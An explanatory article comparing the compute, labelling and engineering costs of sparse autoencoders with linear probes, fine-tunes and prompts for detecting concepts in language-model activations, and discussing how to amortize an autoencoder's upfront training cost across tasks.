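# Counting the training cost of sparse autoencoders when comparing them with task-specific methods

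## What is being compared, and why is the cost disputed?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The training uses no labels and happens once. Researchers can then use the same SAE for many tasks, from spotting harmful requests to changing what the model writes about. A linear probe is a classifier, much smaller than an SAE, that a researcher fits to one task with labelled examples. Several research groups have compared the two on the same tasks, mostly to see which is more accurate. But training an SAE takes far more computation than fitting a probe, and researchers disagree about how much of that computation to count when comparing the two on a single task.

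### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each vector has 768 entries. A single entry seldom has a clear meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations and has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

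Researchers use SAEs to undo the overlap. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z:

z = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is a direction in activation space, and the columns together make up the dictionary. Each entry of z is a latent, whose value gives the strength of one dictionary direction in x. In the standard version, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small over a great many activations:

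‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the latents' absolute values times a constant λ, pushes most latents to zero on any given token. Newer designs build the sparsity into σ. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every latent below a threshold.

This procedure does not name the latents. People work out afterwards what each latent stands for, usually by showing a second language model the passages on which it is active and asking for a description. The descriptions can be poor. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that the public descriptions they used in *AxBench*, a benchmark for detecting concepts inside a model and steering its output, lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

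### One task and five ways to do it

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. Their detector had to flag a harmful request even inside a jailbreak, a wording that gets around the model's refusals, but let through harmless requests that merely quote harmful text, for instance to ask how many words it contains. They used 4,046 labelled requests for training and 1,014 for validation, and held back another 3,850, from other datasets and with other jailbreaks, as a harder test. They worked with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

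To build a **linear probe**, a researcher runs the model on the labelled requests, saves the activations x at one layer, and fits a single vector w so that w·x is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. This takes labels and a few thousand runs of the model.

A researcher can compute a **steering vector** from the same data without any fitting. The simplest method, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. The dot product of this vector with a new activation gives a detection score. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text, which pushes the output towards the concept.

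**Low-rank fine-tuning**, or LoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices. For this task, LoRA would train the model on the labelled requests to output a verdict. Each training step runs forwards and backwards through the model, so each example takes more compute than it does for a probe.

With a **prompt**, the developer asks the model about a passage directly. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, an OpenAI study, Tillman and Mossing (2025) put each passage into a template that ended by asking whether it contained, for example, violence, and had the model answer yes or no. A prompt can work without any labels.

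An SAE's latents are already trained, but a user still has to find the useful ones, either with labelled examples or, without them, by trusting descriptions of the latents. Smith and colleagues tried single latents and sets of up to 50, which they chose using the same labelled requests that trained the probe. Wu and colleagues likewise tested a version of the SAE method that used 144 labelled examples per concept to choose the latent. Even *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which defends SAEs against *AxBench*, relies on a supervised procedure to select and describe latents.

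Once somebody has chosen a latent, the SAE detector is σ(w·x + b), where w is one row of the encoder matrix W. The probe uses nearly the same arithmetic, but its w comes from training on a few thousand labelled requests, while the SAE's comes from training on the activations from hundreds of millions or billions of tokens of unlabelled text.

### Four kinds of cost

The *upfront cost* is the one-time cost of making a reusable tool, before attempting any task. For an SAE, it includes running the language model over a large body of text to produce the activations. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) identifies this step, rather than the SAE's own training, as the dominant expense. Probes and prompts have no upfront cost of this kind. All five methods need the language model, so its cost can be left out of the comparison.

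The *per-task cost* is what each further task adds in labels, compute and people's time.

The *running cost* is the computation the finished method adds for each token it processes in use. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, put the extra computation at virtually nothing. A single JumpReLU latent adds about as little, because a monitor can compute it without the others. A TopK SAE needs its whole encoder, because each latent's value depends on how it ranks against the rest. Prompting takes a lot of computation, but Tillman and Mossing point out that a developer checking N categories can reduce it by putting the category at the end of the template. One pass over the conversation then serves all N categories, and each adds only a short ending. If the template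 names the category first, each category needs its own full pass over the conversation.

The *amortized cost* of a task, in the accounting sense, is the tool's upfront cost divided by the number of tasks it serves, plus the per-task cost.

| Method | Once, before any task | For each new task | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations from a large body of text; SAE training; descriptions of latents | Finding the right latents, usually with labels | One dot product per latent, or a full encoder pass |
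| Linear probe | Nothing | Labelled examples; a quick fit | One dot product |
| Steering vector | Nothing | Labelled examples; two averages | One dot product to detect, one vector addition to steer |
| Low-rank fine-tune | Nothing | Labelled examples; training through the whole model | A run of the altered model |
| Prompt | Nothing | Writing and testing the wording | Extra tokens through the whole model |

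### Two views of the bill

In *Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a song he wrote about the dispute, *AxBench* co-author Christopher Potts (2026) calls SAEs "extraordinarily expensive as a technology". He writes that, along many dimensions, thousands or even millions of tiny supervised models would be cheaper to train than one large SAE. This comparison spreads the SAE's cost over a very large number of tasks and still finds it too high. His supporting figure is less decisive, because the estimate of more than $200,000 in training compute covers all of Gemma Scope, the suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind published for every layer of its Gemma 2 models, and he gives no figure for a single SAE. He also argues that if a single SAE's dictionary lacks the concept a researcher wants, the remedy is to change the settings and train again. The researcher may therefore have to pay the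 upfront cost more than once.

Wu and colleagues make the same complaint more mildly, concluding that supervised methods match the scale of SAEs and perform better at lower cost. They kept their training sets small partly so that this would hold. Smith and colleagues call SAE training a "major up front cost" and doubt that even several successful applications would justify the cost of the training and the research behind it.

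The opposing view is that an SAE is shared infrastructure. On this view, counting an SAE's whole training cost against the first classifier built with it is as odd as counting a language model's whole training cost against the first question a user types into it. People seem to act on this view more often than they argue for it. Tillman and Mossing trained one SAE and used it to look for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews. They treat the ability to train an SAE as a yes-or-no condition, separate from how many labels are available and how much compute is available in use. This keeps the upfront cost separate from the individual tasks, but it is a way of organising experiments, not an argument about how to divide that cost among them. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma models because SAEs for them already existed, so they didn't have to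 train any.

The disagreement is partly about who pays to train the SAE. A researcher who downloads a finished SAE can ignore the upfront cost, but a company with a new model and no SAE for it must pay the full cost, and needs a rough idea of how many tasks it will use the SAE for.

The infrastructure view also assumes that the tool is general, but researchers often adapt it. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic built detectors for prompts about biological weapons. They trained their SAEs on text with extra biology data, which improved results on most of their test sets. Smith and colleagues gave the Gemma Scope SAEs further training on chat conversations before the main comparison. An SAE trained on chat data could still serve many tasks, but one trained on extra biology data serves fewer, and at least some of its cost belongs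 with the biology task. Tillman and Mossing avoided this problem by using no data from their four tasks to train the SAE.

Training an SAE can also improve the method it is compared with. While inspecting latents, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best at separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting quirks, then trained the probe on the cleaner data. They acknowledge that this puts SAEs at a slight disadvantage in the comparison, though they think they could have found the quirks in other ways given more time. A comparison that counts the SAE's full training cost but only its own detection score as a benefit leaves out this help to the probe.

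A separate objection concerns the choice of task. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks, in a published exchange about the DeepMind results, argued that interpretability is most valuable where nobody has data that isolates what they want to detect. His example is a model that has one mechanism for giving the correct answer and another for giving the answer a person believes to be correct. If the two answers nearly always agree, labelled examples will not separate the mechanisms. If that is right, it does not matter how little compute a probe needs per task, because the labels it depends on are unavailable. One commenter replied that the problem should rarely arise for a developer who puts as much effort into making data as into interpretability. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) similarly distinguishes tasks that start from a known concept from tasks that aim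 to find one, and argues that the promise of SAEs lies in the second kind.

### Amortized inference

"Amortized" has a second meaning in this literature, and it has nothing to do with the number of tasks. Take the dictionary D as given. The best sparse code for an activation x is then the z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Sparse coding, an older technique, solves this problem separately for each activation by making repeated small corrections. The encoder of an SAE instead computes z in one pass, using the same weights for every input. Statisticians call this amortized inference because the work of learning the weights is spread over all later inputs. It is less accurate than solving for each activation separately, and the *amortization gap* is the difference between the code the encoder produces and the best code available. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026)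 notes that this gap closes only if the encoder is expressive enough and well enough trained.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that the standard encoder can't close the gap. Suppose there are three concepts, of which at most two occur together, and the activations have two dimensions. The encoder computes three numbers from two, so before it applies σ, the results lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Since σ acts on each number separately, it cannot map every point on that plane to the right combination of concepts. The theorem extends this to larger cases, including ones where compressed sensing theory guarantees that a better procedure could recover the concepts, up to their signs.

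It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On small artificial datasets where the true concepts were known, O'Neill and colleagues found that sparse coding recovered the codes more than 10% better than an SAE when both methods also had to learn the dictionary. On activations from GPT-2 Small, both had a median score of about 0.6 in an automated test of how well short descriptions predict when a latent is active. O'Neill and colleagues attribute sparse coding's weak result to imperfect training. An encoder with one extra hidden layer, which still processes each input in a single pass, scored highest, at 0.83. All these SAEs used the plain design, so the experiments don't show how large the gap is for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

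Narrowing the gap tends to take more compute. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a method that works out the code for each activation separately. Its dictionaries are much more consistent across training runs, but it needs more computation than a single-pass SAE, both in training and in use. Whether the better dictionary is worth the extra computation again depends on how many tasks it will be used for.

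## What does each method cost?

Most published cost figures for SAEs cover whole suites, while most for probes cover running a single probe. A worked example puts the two on the same scale. Its totals are rule-of-thumb estimates, and its prices are assumed.

### One SAE

Suppose a developer wants an SAE with 131,072 latents for the middle layer of a language model. The model has 9.2 billion parameters, about the size of Gemma 2 9B, and its activations have 3,584 entries. The developer trains the SAE on 8 billion tokens, as *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) did for SAEs of this size.

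The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. Running a language model forwards takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. To reach the middle layer, the developer runs only the first half of the model, or 4.6 billion parameters. Collecting the activations therefore takes

2 × 4.6 billion × 8 billion ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

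Training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. The encoder and the decoder each have 3,584 × 131,072 weights, about 940 million in all, so training the SAE takes

6 × 0.94 billion × 8 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

Together, the two steps take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This is the upfront compute, F, needed before anyone describes the latents. A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second, a reasonable rate for a recent data-centre chip, would take about 83 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $250.

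A published timing supports the training half of this estimate. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds, using eight of Google's TPUv3 chips at about 51% of their peak speed. Each chip peaks at 123 trillion FLOPs per second, so the batch took about 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs, close to the rule of thumb's 2.3 × 10¹³. At that speed, the eight chips would process 8 billion tokens in about a day.

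The estimate assumes that the developer gets the settings right the first time. In practice, nobody knows the best level of sparsity in advance, and Lieberum and colleagues released about five SAEs with different sparsity levels for each combination of location and size. Collecting the activations once and training five SAEs on them would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or $620. Collection makes up about 60% of the compute for one SAE but only a quarter for five. The claim in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* that collection takes most of the compute therefore holds for the single SAE in this example, but not for the five.

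### Storing the activations

A developer who trains several SAEs on the same activations must store the activations, recompute them for each SAE, or train all the SAEs at once. Lieberum and colleagues stored them. At 32-bit precision, 8 billion tokens' worth of activations from one location in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes of disk. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once, though the exact numbers depend on the model and the infrastructure.

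For a developer who rents hardware, recomputing activations may be cheaper than storing them. At an assumed cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the activations in the example costs about $2,300 a month, while computing them again takes about 50 GPU-hours, or $150. Such a developer would do better to compute each batch once and feed it to several SAEs straight away. Lieberum and colleagues also favour generating activations during training when disk space is short, disks are slow, or the developer already knows which settings to use.

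Disk speed matters because an SAE is a shallow network that processes its training data quickly. Training one on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data required reading more than a gibibyte per second. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers so that data read once from disk could supply several training runs.

### From one SAE to a suite

Training SAEs for every layer takes much more compute than training one. Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs, or more than 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately. Google DeepMind (2024) put the compute for the suite at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the suite took at least 6 × 10²², roughly 500 times as much as the single SAE in the example. At the same assumed speed and price,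 that is about 44,000 GPU-hours and $130,000, the same order of magnitude as the $200,000 or more that Potts quotes.

Most of this compute went to training dictionaries. For Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three locations in each of 42 layers: the output of the attention heads, which move information between tokens; the output of the feed-forward network (MLP); and the residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer. With about five sparsity levels at each location, that makes about 630 SAEs with 131,072 latents. At 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, they account for about 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly half of the suite's total. Running the whole model once over 8 billion tokens supplies the activations for all 630 and takes only about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

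Google DeepMind released the successor suite in December 2025, covering five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve SAEs (three locations, two sizes and two sparsity levels) and eight transcoders for every layer of every model. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a layer's MLP from the MLP's input. The team also adapted all 20 to the chat version of each model, which brings the count to 40 per layer, not counting the extra sizes it trained at four selected layers. Google DeepMind (2025) put the data stored for the project at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first suite.

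*Gemma Scope 2* also includes dictionaries that span several layers at once, which take much more compute to train. Each latent can help rebuild the activations of many layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the compute in a simple implementation. McDougall and colleagues wrote code that skips the latents that are zero, which made compute grow roughly linearly instead. They also saved training time by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries, and they made the chat versions by training the existing SAEs further on conversations.

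A suite can also be much smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), released in May 2026, covers seven models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with up to 35 billion parameters. It has two SAEs per layer, trained only on the residual stream, for a total of 544. Assuming each SAE was trained on 8 billion tokens, a figure borrowed from Gemma Scope, the whole suite would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a fifth of Gemma Scope's total. That much GPU time would cost about $27,000.

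### Larger dictionaries and larger models

The example also depends on the size of the dictionary. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. In smaller runs, they measured how many tokens an SAE with n latents needs before it stops improving. The number grew roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 Small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. The compute per token is proportional to n, so the total compute needed to train an SAE fully grows roughly as n^1.6 to n^1.65. Doubling the dictionary therefore takes about three times as much compute, and ten times as many latents take 40 to 45 times as much.

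Developers do not always train SAEs to convergence. OpenAI's team lacked the compute to do so for its 16-million-latent SAE. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest dictionaries on 4 billion tokens and ones 64 times as large on 16 billion, a fourfold increase. Gao's exponents imply that the increase should have been at least twelvefold.

Gao and colleagues also found that, at a fixed number of active latents, a larger language model needs a larger dictionary to reach the same reconstruction error. So a developer with a frontier model probably wants more latents, and also pays more for each activation. The $250 price of the SAE is a fair guide for a 9-billion-parameter model but a poor one for GPT-4 or its successors.

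Some of the compute can also be wasted on latents that die, meaning that they stop activating on any input. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in Gao and colleagues' tests. The team reduced the share to 7% in its largest SAE by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a training term that reactivates dead latents. The extra term increased the compute by about 10%. Large dictionaries also need specialised engineering. The team split its largest SAE 512 ways across its hardware, and it estimates that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at that scale.

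### Cheaper ways to train

The largest saving that Gao and colleagues report comes from using sparsity to reduce computation. A simple implementation of a training step performs six large matrix multiplications. The encoder's forward pass has to compute every latent, because nobody knows beforehand which ones will be active. The other five multiplications only need the active latents, a few dozen out of many thousands. Skipping the inactive latents in those five could in theory cut training compute by up to a factor of six. In the worked example, training would fall from 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to about 0.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The total would fall by only a third, since collecting the activations takes as much compute as before.

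Two other designs reduce the compute the encoder needs. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one of them.

In a Switch SAE, a small router sends each activation to one of several smaller SAEs, called experts, and only that expert runs. With 128 experts, each activation takes up to 128 times fewer FLOPs, and the result still matches an SAE of the plain design. However, a Switch SAE rebuilds activations less accurately than a TopK SAE with the same number of latents, though more accurately than one that uses the same compute. It also works less well on attention and MLP outputs, two of the three locations per layer in Gemma Scope.

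KronSAE, the design in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), computes two short lists of numbers, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and takes the square root of each product to get a latent's value. A latent is active only if both of the entries that produce it are. For example, lists of 4 and 8 entries produce 32 latents from 12 rows of encoder weights instead of 32, so the encoder needs over 60% fewer weights. In tests on models of about 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, with the same number of training tokens, KronSAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as a TopK SAE. As the dictionaries grew, this gap narrowed and KronSAE's advantage in training speed increased.

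Layer grouping, the method of *Group-SAE* (2024), trains one SAE for each group of neighbouring layers, which reduces training compute by a factor of roughly the number of layers in each group. Dividing a 42-layer model into seven groups would mean training seven SAEs instead of 42. That is a sixfold saving for a developer who wants to cover the whole model, but no saving for one who needs only a single layer.

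None of these methods reduces the compute needed to collect the activations. Even if training the dictionary took no compute, the single SAE in the example would still require 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, just under 40% less than the original total. The methods could reduce a suite's total by a much larger percentage, because nearly all of its compute goes to training.

### Describing the latents

To search a trained SAE by concept, people still need descriptions of its latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents an automated pipeline that runs the SAE over 10 million tokens of text and has Llama 3.1 70B describe each latent from 40 short passages. The pipeline then tests each description by checking whether a language model can use it to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent.

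Writing the descriptions is cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost at $200 per million latents. That looks low, because the passages alone come to 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost about $435 per million latents at the token price their other estimates imply. Testing costs far more:

| Test of a description | Llama 70B, per 100,000 latents | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
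| Detection: does this passage activate the latent? | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing: are the right words marked? | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

In simulation, the older method, a model predicts how strongly the latent responds to each token. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings at least as well as simulation did, with a correlation of 0.69 compared with 0.60. A still cheaper test, which compares numerical representations of the description and the passages, costs about $50 per 100,000 latents, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

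Describing the 131,072 latents in the example and running one detection test on each with Llama would cost about $800, three times the GPU bill for the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a higher actual cost with the same pipeline, about $50 for 540 latents ($5 for the descriptions and $45 for the tests). At that rate, all 131,072 latents would cost about $12,000. Testing all of the 30 million or so latents in Gemma Scope's main release would cost about $176,000 even at the lower price, more than the estimated GPU cost for the suite.

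Few users need a description of every latent. The researchers had already picked out the 540 latents as specific to a language. Someone who finds latents with labelled examples can likewise pay to describe only those, which replaces a large upfront cost with a small cost per task. But they then can't search the dictionary without labels.

Even a full labelling run leaves some latents without descriptions. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of text, 15% of the latents in a Gemma 2 9B SAE of this size never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. Describing the rarely active ones requires more text. Newer methods also use more computation per latent. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations, then tests and revises them over many turns, while the standard pipeline generates a description once.

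### Probes, fine-tunes and prompts

Now suppose the developer has 1,000 labelled texts of 200 tokens each (200,000 tokens in total) and wants a detector for one concept. To train a linear probe, the developer runs the language model up to its middle layer on each text, which takes 2 × 4.6 billion × 200,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Fitting the probe to the averaged activations adds about 0.001% to that, even with a thousand passes over the data.

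An SAE probe, a classifier that uses the SAE's latents as its inputs, needs the same activations plus one pass through the encoder, for a total of about 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. Fine-tuning updates all 9.2 billion parameters, so three passes over the texts take 3 × 6 × 9.2 billion × 200,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Low-rank fine-tuning takes about a third less because it does not compute gradients for the frozen weights.

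A prompt needs no training, but testing one on all 1,000 texts takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, twice as much as the probe. Trying more prompts does not always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports eight alternatives to its original prompt for detecting cyberattack requests, none of which beat the original on both false alarms and missed attacks.

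The SAE takes about 65,000 times as much compute as one probe and 3,600 times as much as one fine-tune. The gap in money is much smaller, because people cost more than GPUs at this scale. Suppose an annotator earns $30 an hour and labels a text in 30 seconds, and an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs one day for a detector and two weeks for an SAE.

| | Compute (FLOPs) | GPU time | GPU cost | Labels or descriptions | Engineer |
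|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, once | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 83 hours | $250 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Linear probe, each task | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds | Under 1 cent | $250 | $800 |
| SAE probe, each task | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 5 seconds | Under 1 cent | $250 | $800 |
| Fine-tune, each task | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | 83 seconds | 7 cents | $250 | $800 |

On these assumptions, the SAE costs about $9,000 and the probe about $1,050, a ratio of about nine instead of 65,000. The ratio depends heavily on the estimate of two weeks of engineering time, which could be two days with existing training code or several months for a very large model. The number of tasks needed to justify training an SAE therefore depends on whether we count FLOPs or dollars. By either measure, an SAE probe that uses the same 1,000 labels saves nothing on an individual task.

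Labels can be much cheaper than $250. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write and label their training texts and label their test texts, and they checked samples by hand. Paulo and colleagues' figures for Claude imply a price of $3 per million tokens, at which a model can label 1,000 short texts for a dollar or two. McKenzie and colleagues also found that adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved it.

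A probe for a real product can cost much more than the example suggests. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on 3,175 examples but validated and tested them on about 68,000, some of which cybersecurity experts had written or labelled. They trained each design from 100 random starting points, which lowered the error only slightly, and used an automated system to search for better designs. Long inputs were the largest expense. Gemini accepts up to about a million tokens, and the activations for texts that long did not fit in the training chips' memory. Training on them raised the cost 22-fold. The team avoided this by designing probes that could be trained on short texts and still work on long ones. These had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 2.4% for a probe trained on long texts.

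A detector built from an SAE would also need much of that work, such as writing hard test cases and checking long inputs. This adds to the cost of both methods and so brings the ratio between them even closer to 1.

### Running costs

In the example, a linear probe or a single JumpReLU latent adds about 7,000 FLOPs per token to the model's own 18 billion. A TopK SAE needs a full encoder pass, which adds about 940 million, as much as 131,072 linear probes but only about 5% of the model's own compute.

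All of these methods take far less compute than a second language model that reads every conversation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to spot conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes performed about as well as monitors built from language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and took roughly a millionth of the compute to run. Simple arithmetic gives the same ratio, since a linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B takes about 16,000 FLOPs per token and a monitor with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion. The comparison leaves out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is justified only if the developer itself runs the monitored model.

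Kramár and colleagues report that probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash have error rates close to those of a prompted language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google now uses such probes in its Gemini products.

Still, a probe is not always accurate enough to work alone. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, against 55% for the best language model, when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless conversations raised an alarm. Both teams therefore tested cascades, in which a probe runs on every input and passes uncertain cases to a language model. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and error was lowest when about 8% of requests went to Flash. The error bars were wide, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

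Nearly all of a cascade's running cost comes from the language model in the second stage. Replacing the probe with an SAE latent would hardly change the cost of the first stage. It could change the total only by changing how many cases the language model processes, which depends on the SAE detector's accuracy.

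## How should the upfront cost enter a comparison?

In the worked example, the SAE costs about $9,000 before anyone uses it, while a linear probe costs about $1,050 for each task. Researchers who compare the two can charge the full $9,000 to the task at hand, ignore it because somebody has already paid it, divide it by the number of tasks the SAE serves, or give the probe an equal budget. Each of these four rules suits some decisions and gives the wrong answer for others.

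### Charging all of it or none of it

*Routing Should Pay for Itself* (2026) includes upfront costs when it compares routers, programs that send each query to one of several language models. To train a router, a developer first runs sample queries through the models to see which ones answer well. The paper counts each of these runs toward the upfront cost of the router that learns from it. With N queries and M models, this is N × M runs for a router that needs every result, and 2N for one that tries two models per query. The paper applies the same rule to the rival methods, but it leaves out the cost of training the router itself.

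This rule is right for an SAE that only one task will ever use. The Anthropic SAEs with extra biology data come close to that. For a general SAE, the result depends on the order of the tasks. If a company trains an SAE to detect harassment and uses it a week later to detect violence, the harassment detector appears to cost $9,000 more than the violence detector, although the work was the same. A company that made each team justify the full cost of an SAE by itself might never train one, even if a hundred teams would use it.

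Anyone who downloads a finished SAE is right to ignore the cost of training it. Google DeepMind has already spent the compute on Gemma Scope, for example, so that is a sunk cost and no reason to use or avoid the suite. The user only needs to ask whether the SAE will do better on the next task than the alternatives, after allowing for the work of finding the right latents.

The sunk-cost argument applies only to SAEs that already exist. Suppose a paper tests a downloaded SAE, leaves out its training cost and recommends the method to a company with a new model. That company would still have to pay to train an SAE, so the paper has left out the company's largest expense.

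Researchers similarly seldom add the cost of pretraining a language model to the cost of fine-tuning it. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) praise the public release of pretrained models because it saves other people from having to train them again. But when a probe and an SAE are applied to the same language model, both depend on its pretraining, so that cost cancels out of the comparison. The cost of training the SAE remains because the probe doesn't use the SAE.

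A closer precedent is *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019), which compared three ways of judging whether film reviews are positive. Two used ELMo, an early pretrained language model, and the third used only simple word vectors. The comparison counted the hours spent training each classifier but not the training of ELMo, which favoured the two methods that used it. That was reasonable for readers who could download ELMo, but it would have misled anyone who had to train a similar model for a new language.

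### Dividing it by the number of tasks

For K tasks, the amortized cost per task is F/K + m, where F is the upfront cost and m is the per-task cost. If an SAE probe costs $1,050 per task, the same as a plain probe, the amortized cost is about $1,960 per task for 10 tasks and $1,140 for 100. It approaches $1,050 as the number of tasks grows but never falls below it.

The upfront cost per use depends on which uses the author counts. *AIM* (2026) describes a router for groups of models that debate questions about images, sound and video. Nearly all its one-time compute goes to running debates on training questions. The paper divides its one-time compute by the number of questions in its own evaluation, which gives 107 tokens per image question, 1,443 per audio question and 19,337 per video question. A test set twice as large would have halved all three figures without reducing the compute used.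 Similarly, an author could divide the SAE's $9,000 cost by the four tasks in Tillman and Mossing's study, which gives about $2,260 per task, or by a benchmark's 113 tasks, which gives $80.

One remedy is to show the result for several levels of use. *Full-Cycle Energy Consumption Benchmark for Low-Carbon Computer Vision* (2021) does this for image models, measuring energy over a model's whole life.

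A developer who has yet to train the SAE needs a forecast. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, made the same kind of calculation for language models. A small model can match a larger one if it trains on more text, so a developer can spend more on training to save compute in use. They look for the model size N and the number of training tokens D that give the desired quality at the lowest total compute:

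6 × N × D + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens can reduce total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. If the developer expects little use, the saving disappears. Sardana and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes developers can estimate demand before training.

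Once the SAE exists, its average cost should no longer affect decisions. A team choosing a method for the company's fortieth task should treat the $9,000 as a sunk cost, just as an outside user would. The forecast matters only when the company decides whether to train the SAE.

### Matching the rule to the decision

| Decision | Upfront cost to count | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Use a downloaded SAE for a task | Choosing and checking the SAE | Is it better than the alternatives on this task? |
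| Train an SAE for a new model | Compute, descriptions and staff time, including failed runs | Will it serve enough tasks to repay this? |
| Fund a research programme | Future spending on researchers and on all the SAEs they will train | Would other research achieve more for the same money? |

The right choice can differ across the three decisions. For example, a researcher may be right to use a free SAE on Gemma 2 while a company is right not to train one for its own model. The total cost of training SAEs also grows quickly. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls computational cost a major barrier to wider use of SAEs, because developers usually train a separate one for each layer.

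Smith and colleagues faced the third decision. The cost of Gemma Scope was already sunk, so they only had to decide how the team should spend its time from then on. After linear probes outperformed SAEs in their tests, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work.

### The break-even number

For the second decision, a developer can calculate how many tasks would repay the SAE. Suppose the developer has K similar tasks. The rival method costs m_R per task and reaches quality q_R, while the SAE method costs m_S and reaches q_S. If one unit of quality is worth v, the net values are

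rival: K × (v·q_R − m_R)

SAE: K × (v·q_S − m_S) − F

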